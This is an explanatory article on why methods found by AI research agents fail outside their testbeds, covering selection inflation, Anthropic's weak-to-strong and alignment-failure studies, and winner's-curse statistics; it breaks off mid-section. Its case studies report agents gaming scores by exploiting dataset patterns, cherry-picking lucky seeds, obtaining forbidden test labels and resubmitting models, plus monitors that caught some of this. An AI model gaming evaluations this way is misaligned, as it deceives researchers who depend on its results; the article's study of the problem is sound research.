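# Telling overfitting to a testbed from genuine method failure in automated research

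## What are the possible explanations when a machine-found method fails outside its testbed?

In automated machine-learning research, AI agents invent and test new methods. An agent here is a language model that can write code, run it and act on the result over many steps. A method is any recipe for building or training a model, such as a rule for discarding misleading training examples or a new formula for penalising a model's errors. Agents try their candidate methods on small models and fixed datasets, where each trial takes little compute, and keep the ones that score best. Researchers then apply the best-scoring method where they want to use it, usually on a larger model and different data, and the improvement sometimes shrinks or disappears.

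An improvement that disappears outside the testbed has several possible causes, and they all produce the same pattern of a good score followed by a poor one. The search may have fitted quirks of its evaluation data. The method may rely on something that only the testbed's small models or original datasets have. The engineers may have made mistakes when they moved the method to the new setting. Or the method may never have helped, even in the testbed where it scored well.

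Such cases matter more as laboratories hand more of their research to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents finished 46% of delegated tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, among tasks that take a person two to four hours. The mix of tasks changed in between, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise.

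### The automated research loop

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes the loop in its simplest form. The agent receives a description of the task and some starter code for training a model. In each round, it edits the code, trains a model, submits the model for scoring and uses the score to decide what to change next. The longest runs last several hundred rounds. After the final round, the agent reports the model with the best score.

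Larger systems run many such agents side by side. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that runs eight agents at once. A controlling program keeps the finished solutions in a pool, ranks them by score, and selects which ones the agents will modify or combine next, strongly favoring the highest-ranked. In either form, an automated research loop repeats the same steps: propose a method, run it, read a score, and choose what to try next.

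A model learns from training data. The agent compares its candidates on validation data, which are separate from the training data. Test data are a third set, reserved for judging the result at the end. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, Bertran and colleagues set aside 50,000 images for training, let the agent request scores on another 5,000, and kept a last 5,000 whose scores the agent never saw.

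Researchers use the term "held-out score" too broadly, for any score on examples outside the training data. This includes validation scores, because the model never trained on those examples, even though the agent chose the model because it did well on them. A dataset labelled "test" has the same defect once an agent has queried it a few hundred times. It is safer to name data by their use. The search set is the evaluation data whose scores guide the search. A sealed set is evaluation data that the agents have not touched and that played no part in selecting the winner. Hambardzumyan and colleagues hid a tenth of their labelled data from the search but used it to pick the final winner, so it was not a sealed set. They took their reported results from a separate test set.

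The seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It can fix the initial values of a model's parameters and the order of the training examples, so the same method scores somewhat differently with different seeds. The baseline is the existing method a new one has to beat, and the gain is the new method's score minus the baseline's. A proxy model is a small model that takes little compute and stands in for the large one researchers care about. The testbed consists of the models, the datasets, the metric (the quantity the score measures), the seeds and the compute budget. The target setting is the models and data people intend to use the method on.

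### How a gain can vanish

One hypothetical case can illustrate all the explanations. Agents search for a rule that removes misleading examples from the training data. They try 200 variants on a proxy model, and the best one beats the baseline of keeping all the data by four points of accuracy. Engineers then apply the rule to a large model and find almost no gain.

Part of the four points may be luck. Each score depends on both the method's merit and chance effects of the particular search set and seed, so picking the highest of 200 scores selects for both merit and luck. Selection inflation is the winner's score in the search minus its expected score on fresh data and fresh seeds from the same testbed. Adaptive reuse, which means choosing new candidates based on earlier scores on the same data, can add to this inflation because later rounds build on chance effects that raised scores in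 earlier ones.

Bertran and colleagues study a similar quantity, the gap $R(\hat{h}) - \hat{R}(\hat{h})$, where $\hat{h}$ is the model that the agent reports, $\hat{R}$ is its average loss on the validation data, and $R$ is its expected loss on new examples from the same source. Their gap describes one trained model, but a conclusion about a method has to hold for models that nobody has trained yet. If a lucky seed produced an unusually good model, that model stays good on fresh data, but an engineer who retrains with another seed loses the advantage. Selection inflation therefore includes fresh seeds as well as fresh data.

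The rule may also have worked for a reason that holds only on the testbed. Suppose the small datasets contain many wrong labels and the large model's data contain few. The gain was real and would appear again on the testbed with fresh data and seeds, but the rule has little to remove in the target setting. Setting dependence means that a gain is real on the testbed but relies on features the target setting lacks. The missing feature can also be in the model, for instance if wrong labels mislead a small model but a large one learns well despite them.

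Another possible explanation is that the rule can help the large model, but the engineers applied or tested it poorly. They may have copied a cut-off that suited the proxy model but discards half the useful examples in the new data. They may have compared two runs of the rule with a baseline tuned over years, or used too few test examples to detect a one-point gain. Execution shortfall is the part of a method's achievable gain that is lost to poor implementation, tuning or measurement. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, suspected execution shortfall when a method that Anthropic's agents had found on small models brought no gain beyond the noise in production training.

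The four points may also have come from something other than the rule. A model that trains on fewer examples for the same number of steps passes over each of them more often. The extra passes may have caused the gain, and the baseline might have gained just as much from them. A bug in the scoring code can also produce a gain. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found evaluation bugs that produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data. Unlike a gain from luck, a gain from extra passes or a bug can persist with new data and new seeds, because its cause is still present.

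Genuine method failure means that the method gives no useful gain in a given setting, even when it is implemented correctly and compared fairly. The verdict applies only to that setting, since a filter for wrong labels can succeed on dirty data and fail on clean data. Researchers also need to put a number on the smallest gain that counts as useful, preferably before the test. A tenth of a point may be worth having if the filter adds no work, but not if it doubles the work of preparing the data.

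So only some of these explanations imply that the rule fails somewhere. If luck accounts for all four points, the rule fails on the testbed. If the wrong labels explain the whole loss, the rule works on the testbed but fails in the target setting. If the engineers' cut-off caused the loss, the rule may work in both.

### Splitting the lost gain into parts

Several explanations can hold at once, each for a share of the loss. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, faced a similar tangle. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, by repeating the original compilers' procedure as closely as they could, and image classifiers made more errors on the new pictures than on the old. Let $S$ be the original test set and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution behind it, the imagined population of pictures from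 which the compilers sampled. Let $S'$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ be their new counterparts, and $L$ a classifier's error rate. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation always holds. The adaptivity gap is the amount by which the original test set understates the error rate because of tuning on it. The distribution gap is the systematic difference between the two populations, which could arise, for example, if the people compiling the new test set included harder images. The generalization gap is the sampling error of the new test set, which was not used for tuning. With 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either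 way. Because $L$ measures error, a drop in accuracy is negative in this equation.

Recht and colleagues saw no clear way to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap for a single classifier, so they compared many classifiers from a decade of research. If tuning had caused the drop, the newer classifiers, which had been through more rounds of tuning, should have lost some of their lead over the older ones on the new test set. Their lead grew, which pointed to the distribution gap.

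The same device works for gains. The version below is an adaptation and does not appear in their paper. It concerns a method that someone will train afresh, where theirs concerned finished classifiers, and it makes room for mistakes in the transfer. Four gains go into it:

- $G_{\text{search}}$, the winner's gain as the search recorded it
- $G_{\text{testbed}}$, its expected gain on fresh data and fresh seeds from the testbed
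- $G_{\text{target}}$, the gain that it would give in the target setting if properly carried out
- $G_{\text{observed}}$, the gain that someone actually measured there

$$G_{\text{search}} - G_{\text{observed}} = \underbrace{(G_{\text{search}} - G_{\text{testbed}})}_{\text{selection inflation}} + \underbrace{(G_{\text{testbed}} - G_{\text{target}})}_{\text{loss from the change of setting}} + \underbrace{(G_{\text{target}} - G_{\text{observed}})}_{\text{execution shortfall}}$$

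With invented numbers:

$$4.0 - 0.3 = (4.0 - 2.5) + (2.5 - 1.8) + (1.8 - 0.3) = 1.5 + 0.7 + 1.5$$

The method can gain 1.8 points in the target setting, and most of that gain is still recoverable, but someone who knew only the 4.0 and the 0.3 might write it off. If the achievable gain in the target setting were instead zero, with the 4.0, the 2.5 and the 0.3 unchanged, the 0.3 would be noise. The method would then be a genuine failure in the target setting, though still worth 2.5 points on the testbed.

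A failed transfer supplies only the two outer figures. Researchers can estimate $G_{\text{testbed}}$ without much extra work by using a sealed set and some new seeds. $G_{\text{target}}$ is much harder to estimate because it is the gain from a transfer without faults, and no team can be sure that its own transfer had none. Noise aside, the best gain anyone has obtained in the target setting is a lower bound on $G_{\text{target}}$.

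The decomposition has other limits. Its parts match their names only if the baseline's scores are fair throughout. An unlucky seed for the baseline raises $G_{\text{search}}$ just as a lucky seed for the winner does, and the remedy is to run the baseline with several seeds too. The execution shortfall here includes random error in the final measurement, which Recht and colleagues treated as a separate term. Any of the parts can also be negative. For example, a method may help large models more than small ones, and that improvement can hide a good deal of selection inflation.

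The sum also doesn't show what produced the gain. If the four points came from extra passes over the data, some of the gain would probably appear on fresh data too, and we would wrongly credit the filtering rule with a sizable $G_{\text{testbed}}$. To find the error, someone has to give the baseline the same number of passes.

### What each diagnosis calls for

If selection inflation is suspected, the next step is to retest the method on the same testbed with new seeds and a sealed set. This is usually the cheapest check, so it makes sense to run it before spending money on a large model. Setting dependence calls for a wider testbed, with more datasets and more than one model size, so that a trick that works on only one of them no longer wins. An execution shortfall calls for checking the implementation, retuning the method for its new setting and measuring with enough data. If the method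 has genuinely failed in the setting that matters, it makes sense to drop it there. If something else produced the gain, such as extra passes over the data, it makes sense to drop the method too, but whatever did help may be worth adding to the baseline.

A team that mistakes selection inflation for an execution shortfall can spend weeks trying to repair a transfer when there was never anything to transfer. If it instead treats an execution shortfall as a failure, it throws away a working method. That error could also mislead others. Wen and colleagues suggest using agents' complete logs, including dead ends, as a searchable record for other researchers and as training data for later agents. A wrong verdict in such a record could steer later searches away from an idea that works.

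In one case involving research agents, a new diagnosis changed the remedy. According to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, Toledo and colleagues reported in 2025 that agents in Kaggle competitions (online contests in predictive modelling) did worse when they searched for longer, and attributed this to overfitting. That explanation suggests stopping the search early. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced the decline when agents drew their own validation splits and reported their own scores. They then fixed one split for all candidates, hid its labels from the agents and did all the scoring outside the agents' control. With the original setup, the agents' average percentile among human competitors fell from 56.8 after 24 hours to 56.3 after 72, whereas with the new setup it rose from 71.8 to 76.0.

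Hambardzumyan and colleagues also checked whether any overfitting remained. If a search has overfitted its search set, choosing the final winner on unseen data should give a noticeably better result than choosing it on that same set. It made little difference. They concluded that the earlier decline came from inconsistent scoring, which let weak candidates win through a favourable split, though they allow that true overfitting may appear as agents get more compute. The new arrangement changed several things at once, so the comparison does not show which helped most. Lucky splits and overfitting are both forms of selection inflation, and a retest on sealed data would catch either. But lucky splits are fixed by keeping the split constant, while overfitting requires fresh data or a shorter search. Shortening the searches here would have lost the four points gained in the extra two days.

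## What happened when Anthropic's AI agents searched for a training method?

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which nine AI agents searched for better ways to train a strong model from a weak model's labels. On small models, the agents' methods worked far better than those that two human researchers had tuned. Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and measured no clear gain. In a second Anthropic study, published in August, agents worked on a different task under stricter controls, and their methods still worked on new tests and on somewhat larger models.

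### The weak-to-strong problem

People may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed an experiment that imitates this situation, with a weak model in the human's place. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. To find the best performance the student could reach, they also trained the larger model on correct labels.

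The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

where "weak" is the teacher's performance and "weak-to-strong" is the student's after learning from the teacher. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 65%. The PGR is then 5/20, or 0.25. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had seen the correct labels scores 1. The size of the gap affects how much luck matters. When the gap is 20 points, one lucky point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR, but when the gap is 5 points it adds 0.2.

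When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, they typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. They recovered much less when predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer. Because they repeatedly checked results against correct labels while developing their methods, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development.

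### The search on small models

Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. These open models have about half a billion and four billion parameters, small enough that a training run took less than two hours. The researchers built three testbeds around this pair. The tasks were to pick the better of two chat responses, judge whether a mathematical solution is correct, and judge whether a program is correct.

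Each testbed had an in-distribution test split, drawn from the same sources as the training data, and an out-of-distribution split, drawn from different or harder material. For chat, the out-of-distribution examples came from other preference datasets. For mathematics, they came from AIME, an American competition, and for coding, they were the harder problems from the same collection as the training data.

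Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task. Their best PGR was 0.23.

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and shared findings and code with the others. They had no access to the correct labels. To test a method, an agent sent the student's predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. There was no limit on the number of submissions. After five days and 800 hours of combined agent time, the best PGR was 0.97. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

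Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's news post *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without such suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 exists partly because the agents had many more hours and could run experiments in parallel. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned the test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 corresponds to $G_{\text{search}}$ in the earlier equation. They do not report retesting the winning method on chat data that the agents had never queried, so it is unknown how much selection inflated the 0.97.

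Wen and colleagues also checked whether the methods were becoming more complicated, which they saw as a possible sign of overfitting to one dataset. Complexity rose with the scores early in the search, then levelled off while the scores kept rising. This is some reassurance that the agents weren't just accumulating special-purpose tricks, but it doesn't address luck, because rerunning the same method with new seeds can raise the best score without adding any code.

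### How two of the methods work

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail and list their PGRs as 0.62 to 0.93, so none of the five is listed at 0.97.

The method with a PGR of 0.93 uses a consistency probe. It relies on the fact that the better of two answers is still the better one when they swap places:

1. Show the student each pair of answers in both orders and record its internal activations. Fit a probe, a small classifier that reads those activations, so that its verdicts stay consistent when the answers swap places. This needs no labels. Consistency alone does not reveal which verdict means "better", so choose the reading that agrees with the teacher more often.
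2. Compare the probe's verdicts with the teacher's labels. Give more weight to examples on which they agree and very little to the rest.
3. Train the student on examples sampled according to these weights, showing each pair in both orders.
4. Make small random changes to the student's trainable parameters, and move towards changes that make its predictions more confident and more consistent under swapping. This step also needs no labels.
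5. Repeat the process with 16 seeds and combine the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

Using 16 seeds makes the result depend less on any one lucky run. It also requires running 16 trained students for every prediction.

The EM posterior method, which had a PGR of 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It first asks the untrained student which answer is better, using several phrasings and both answer orders. The student's preference margin is the difference between the log-probabilities it assigns to the two choices. The further this margin is from zero, the stronger the preference.

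The method then estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of example, using the teacher's confidence, the size and stability of the student's margins, and whether the two models agree. Bayes' rule combines this estimate with the student's own opinion. Suppose the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher chose B. Suppose also that on examples like this one the teacher chooses B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is. Then

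$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

and the method leans towards A despite the teacher's label. The student trains on these corrected probabilities. Its new predictions then help to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, and the method repeats the cycle once more. "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, the standard name for alternating between estimating hidden labels and refitting a model to them.

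If the student rates A and B as equally likely, the same calculation starts from 50% and gives A a probability of 40%. The method then keeps the teacher's choice of B, whether or not B is correct. So it can correct the teacher's choice only where the student's margins carry information.

### Shortcuts that the tests did not catch

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics and coding, they exploited patterns in the datasets that correlated with the right answers, so they needed neither the teacher's labels nor the student's knowledge. They also tried many seeds and kept the one that happened to score best, and they obtained test labels they were not supposed to have. The researchers had predicted none of these shortcuts, and after they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified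 such entries.

The out-of-distribution splits did not expose the dataset shortcuts. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data scored well on those splits too, probably because the splits changed the problems but left the patterns in place. For example, if correct solutions tend to be longer than incorrect ones for both easy and hard problems, a method that picks the longer solution will pass a test on harder problems without judging whether any solution is right. An out-of-distribution split can catch a shortcut only if it breaks the pattern the shortcut relies on, and the researchers had not known which patterns to break.

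Limiting the number of submissions didn't help much either. Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed the shortcuts only when it was as low as around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search. Under any practical cap, the agents used their submissions more carefully and still took the same shortcuts. This makes sense for dataset regularities, since an agent can find them by studying the data and needs only one submission to benefit.

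Because of these shortcuts, the researchers ran the main search on the chat task, which had proved harder to exploit, and kept mathematics and coding for testing the results.

### The transfer to mathematics and coding

Wen and colleagues took two ideas from the chat search and applied them to the other two testbeds. They allowed themselves to retune settings such as the learning rate, but not to add or remove parts of a method.

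The top-scoring idea carried over to both mathematics and coding, with PGRs of 0.94 and 0.47 respectively. Anthropic notes that even the lower figure was double the human baseline. The other idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. It relied heavily on the student's judgements before any training, which were much weaker for code than for mathematics.

These results are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had developed the ideas on different data. A method that had only matched chance patterns in the chat examples would have been unlikely to work on mathematics. But both tests used the same small teacher and student, so they don't show whether the method works with other models. The failure on coding is consistent with a method that depends on its setting, since the method lacked an ingredient there that it had on the other two tasks.

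### The attempt on Claude Sonnet 4

For the production test, Wen and colleagues applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about the helpfulness of chat responses. The best configuration they tried scored 0.5 points higher on held-out data, a difference within the noise. Picking the best configuration may also have slightly inflated that difference.

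Published accounts disagree about which method the researchers tested in production. The researchers' report names the EM posterior method, which had scored 0.78 in the search. Anthropic's news post describes the tested method as the agents' most effective one. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's effect had vanished in production.

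The researchers' report is probably right that the EM posterior method was the one that failed in production. It names the method and points to the description of how it works. Its diagnosis also fits, because Wen and colleagues blame weak preference margins, which the EM posterior method needs to correct labels, whereas the 0.93 method starts from internal activations. If so, the method that failed in production was not the one that scored highest in the search. The top-scoring method, which had carried over to both mathematics and coding, has no reported production test.

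Wen and colleagues attribute the result to the base model's margins, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They took these margins from the model's choice between two responses, which it made by producing a single token, A or B. They suspect that this failed to draw out what the model knew. They had not tried letting it reason before choosing, or comparing the probabilities it assigns to the full responses.

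If better prompting would have produced useful margins, the missing gain is an execution shortfall. But the margins may be weak under any prompt, for example because the production dataset consists largely of close calls on which the model has no strong preference. That would be setting dependence, and the method would be a genuine failure in this setting. Researchers could distinguish the two cases without a full training run by prompting the model in several ways and checking how often its preferences match the known ones. If having the model reason first made the margins accurate, the method would be worth running again.

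Selection may also have inflated the 0.78 score, since nobody has reported a retest with fresh chat data and new seeds. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the score if the EM posterior method was also the idea that scored 0.75 on mathematics. Wen and colleagues do not name that idea, but the description fits the EM posterior method, which draws heavily on the student's judgements before training. If the two are the same, the method's failures on coding and on Sonnet 4 may share a cause.

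The measurement is also consistent with a small real gain. We can't tell from "within the noise" how large an improvement the test could have missed, and the report describes no positive control. The 0.5 points are hard to compare with the 0.78, which is a share of the gap between teacher and ceiling. If that gap were one point in the production setting, half a point would be a PGR of 0.5, but if it were ten points, the PGR would be 0.05.

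Anthropic and the researchers conclude more broadly that agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and datasets they work with. The coding result supports this, but the Sonnet 4 result adds little support because poor questioning is still a plausible explanation for it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite the April study in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* as an example of agents optimising alignment metrics. They argue that at this early stage of automation, people still have to judge how far such results extend beyond the experiment, and that this judgement is hard to check.

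### The August study

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten known kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Their longer account, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the details of their tests.

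For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on an open model with between two and seven billion parameters. They tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

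The evaluator combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if a method fails to improve even one benchmark. For example, a method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero.

The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test examples. Before each training run, they had to describe the method in writing, and a monitoring model compared the description with the code. The monitor also rejected any use of benchmark data or of answers from stronger models. A further benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from the agents throughout.

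The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap on the benchmarks used in the search, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then tested methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted.

They had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test on larger models, so by then it was no longer fully sealed. But they also ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model improvises conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the responses. They had not used these audits to select anything. The chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost all of them, on both the original and the larger models.

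Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged general abilities, but their sample sizes meant the check could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten selected methods. The agents still tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those were resubmissions of the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One of these reached the top three on its leaderboard, though no flagged attempt became a reported method.

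### What happened when agents searched on one benchmark

Chen and colleagues also tested whether using several benchmarks had mattered. They ran a new search for a training method against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output hijack a model, and this time scored the agents on a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others the agents had not optimised for, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%. The negative figure means that the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

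A repeat of the experiment on jailbreaks used three teams of eight agents, with each team scored on a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score. On the tests that each team had not seen, the winning methods' average change in score was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. On two of the benchmarks, methods could also score much higher by making the model refuse harmless requests, but a separate check rejected those methods.

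This is stronger evidence about why a transfer failed than the Sonnet 4 attempt, because the agents, the models being trained and most of the controls were the same as in the main experiments. It suggests that searching on one benchmark tends to find methods specific to that benchmark. The April search used a single task, although its chat data came from several datasets.

Even with several benchmarks, the highest scores may overstate the differences between methods. Chen and colleagues audited four methods for each of two failures, deception and prompt injection, choosing them from different places on the leaderboard. Lower audit scores mean safer behaviour. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The mid-ranked methods therefore already showed most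 of the improvement over the untrained model. Luck may have separated the leaders, or further real gains may have been too small for the audits to detect, and four methods per failure are too few to tell which. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best of about 150 noisy scores biases the winning score upwards.

### The test on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

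The agent searched directly on the Opus checkpoint, so no method moved from a small model to a large one. The result is therefore not the successful production transfer that the April study lacked. The agent also used the Petri audit score to guide its search, so the 65% is the best of more than 50 results on the search set. Picking the best result can inflate that figure through luck, but not the 72%, which is for a model that was not used in the search. The experiment shows that an agent can make progress on a large model when it can test its ideas there, but not whether a method found on a small model would have worked as well.

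### Why comparing the two studies does not isolate a cause

The August methods transferred better, and the stricter controls are a natural explanation. But a great deal else changed between the studies:

| | Wen and colleagues, April | Chen and colleagues, August |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Learn from a weak teacher's labels | Reduce a known alignment failure |
| Agents | Nine, running on Claude Opus 4.6 | Five per failure, running on Claude Opus 4.8 |
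| Score that guided the search | PGR on one task | Geometric mean over three to five benchmarks |
| What the agents submitted | Predictions | Trained models |
| Transfer to a larger model | One method, on Claude Sonnet 4 | One method per failure, on open models up to 4.7 times larger |

The August transfers may have been easier. April's transfer from a four-billion-parameter model to Claude Sonnet 4 was probably a much larger step than August's factor of 4.7, and it also meant moving to a production training system and a new dataset. The August methods only had to beat a model without the extra training, whereas the April search had started from methods that people had already tuned. One failed attempt with one method is also weak evidence of how often the April methods would fail.

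To find out how much the controls contributed, researchers would have to keep the task, agents and models the same. They could repeat the April search with several separate preference datasets in the score, then apply the winning methods from both searches to the same larger model and tune each with equal effort.

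## How much does picking the best of many results exaggerate it?

The best of many noisy scores, such as the 0.97 from Anthropic's April search, tends to be too high even if each score is unbiased. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The size of the exaggeration depends on the number of candidates, how noisy each score was, and how much the candidates really differed.

### The best of 100 worthless methods

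Suppose an agent tries 100 methods and none of them has any effect on accuracy. Each measured gain has a standard error of 1 point. This means that if the agent repeated a measurement many times with new data and seeds, the results would scatter around the true gain with a standard deviation of 1 point. The measured gain of method $k$ is

$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the true gain and $\varepsilon_k$ is an error that averages zero. Here every $\Delta_k$ is zero, so the highest measured gain is just the largest of 100 errors.

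If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error $e$, the probability that one of them is below $x$ is $\Phi(x/e)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the errors are also independent, the probability that all $K$ of them are below $x$ is $\Phi(x/e)^K$. That is the distribution of the largest error, and its mean is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \varepsilon_k\right] = e\,\kappa_K$$

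where $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

| Candidates ($K$) | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa_K$ | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

So the best of the 100 worthless methods appears to gain about 2.5 points on average. Each method has only about a 2% chance of appearing to gain more than 2 points, but there is a 90% chance that at least one will. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the exaggeration by less than a third, while doubling the standard error doubles it. A long search can therefore exaggerate the gain less than a short one if its scores are more precise.

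In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse. Their simplest example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, has three alternatives that each have a true value of zero. Choosing the one with the highest estimate leads to an average disappointment of 0.85 standard errors. The disappointment is smaller when the true values differ, because the best alternative then often has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse*, give an average of 0.54 when the three true values are one standard error apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 because of a simulation error, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly as the true values spread out than that paper reported.

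Despite this exaggeration, the top scorer is still the best choice if all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else is known about the candidates. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, separates choosing an option from estimating how good it is. Someone who only has to choose doesn't need an accurate estimate. A research loop uses the same score to choose a candidate and to estimate how good it is, but only the estimate needs correcting.

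### Correcting a score for luck

The true gains of real candidates vary. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The best estimate of a candidate's true gain, given its score, is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k \mid \hat{\Delta}_k] = \mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}\,(\hat{\Delta}_k - \mu)$$

The fraction of a candidate's lead over the average that is likely to be real equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If noise and real differences contribute equally, the fraction is one half, and a candidate that scored 4 points above average is probably about 2 points better than average. This correction is called shrinkage because it pulls each score towards the average. Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian corrections of this kind as the remedy for the optimizer's curse.

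For the best of 100 candidates with a standard error of 1 point and an average true gain of zero, the formula gives:

| Spread of true gains ($s$) | Winner's average score | Winner's average true gain | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 0.8 |

The number of candidates does not appear in the shrinkage formula. If researchers know $\mu$, $s$ and $e$, they don't need to subtract anything more for having tried 100 methods, because shrinkage already removes the part of a high score expected to be luck. But they have to estimate these quantities. The variance of all the scores is roughly $s^2 + e^2$, so subtracting the known noise variance $e^2$ leaves an estimate of $s^2$. This requires the scores of every candidate, including the failures, not just the top ten.

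A wrong estimate of $s$ makes the correction inaccurate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that assuming too wide a spread leaves some of the bias, and offers a second, independent estimate of the winner as an alternative. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a method for online experiments that keeps the shrinkage but varies its strength between experiments.

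The spread can also change during a search. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) examined public logs from AutoSOTA, a system in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. In the first two rounds, 70% of the changes helped, but from the sixth round on only 43% did. The average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. A correction based on the early rounds would therefore reduce a late winner's score by far too little. The logs count a change as helpful whenever its score beat the previous one, so luck may account for some of the 43%.

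### Measuring the curse in loops that rewrite instructions

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the exaggeration directly in loops where a language model tries to improve the written instruction it follows for a task. In each round, the model sees its current instruction and four examples it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a small search set and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. The main experiments used Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three tasks: sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by purpose (Banking77), and school mathematics (GSM8K). Hu and Tang estimated each instruction's real accuracy on another 600 examples per task that were not used in the search.

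The four versions do not have independent errors. The loop compares all of them with the same current instruction on the same examples, and if that instruction was unlucky on those examples, all four look better than they are. Hu and Tang therefore split the error in two:

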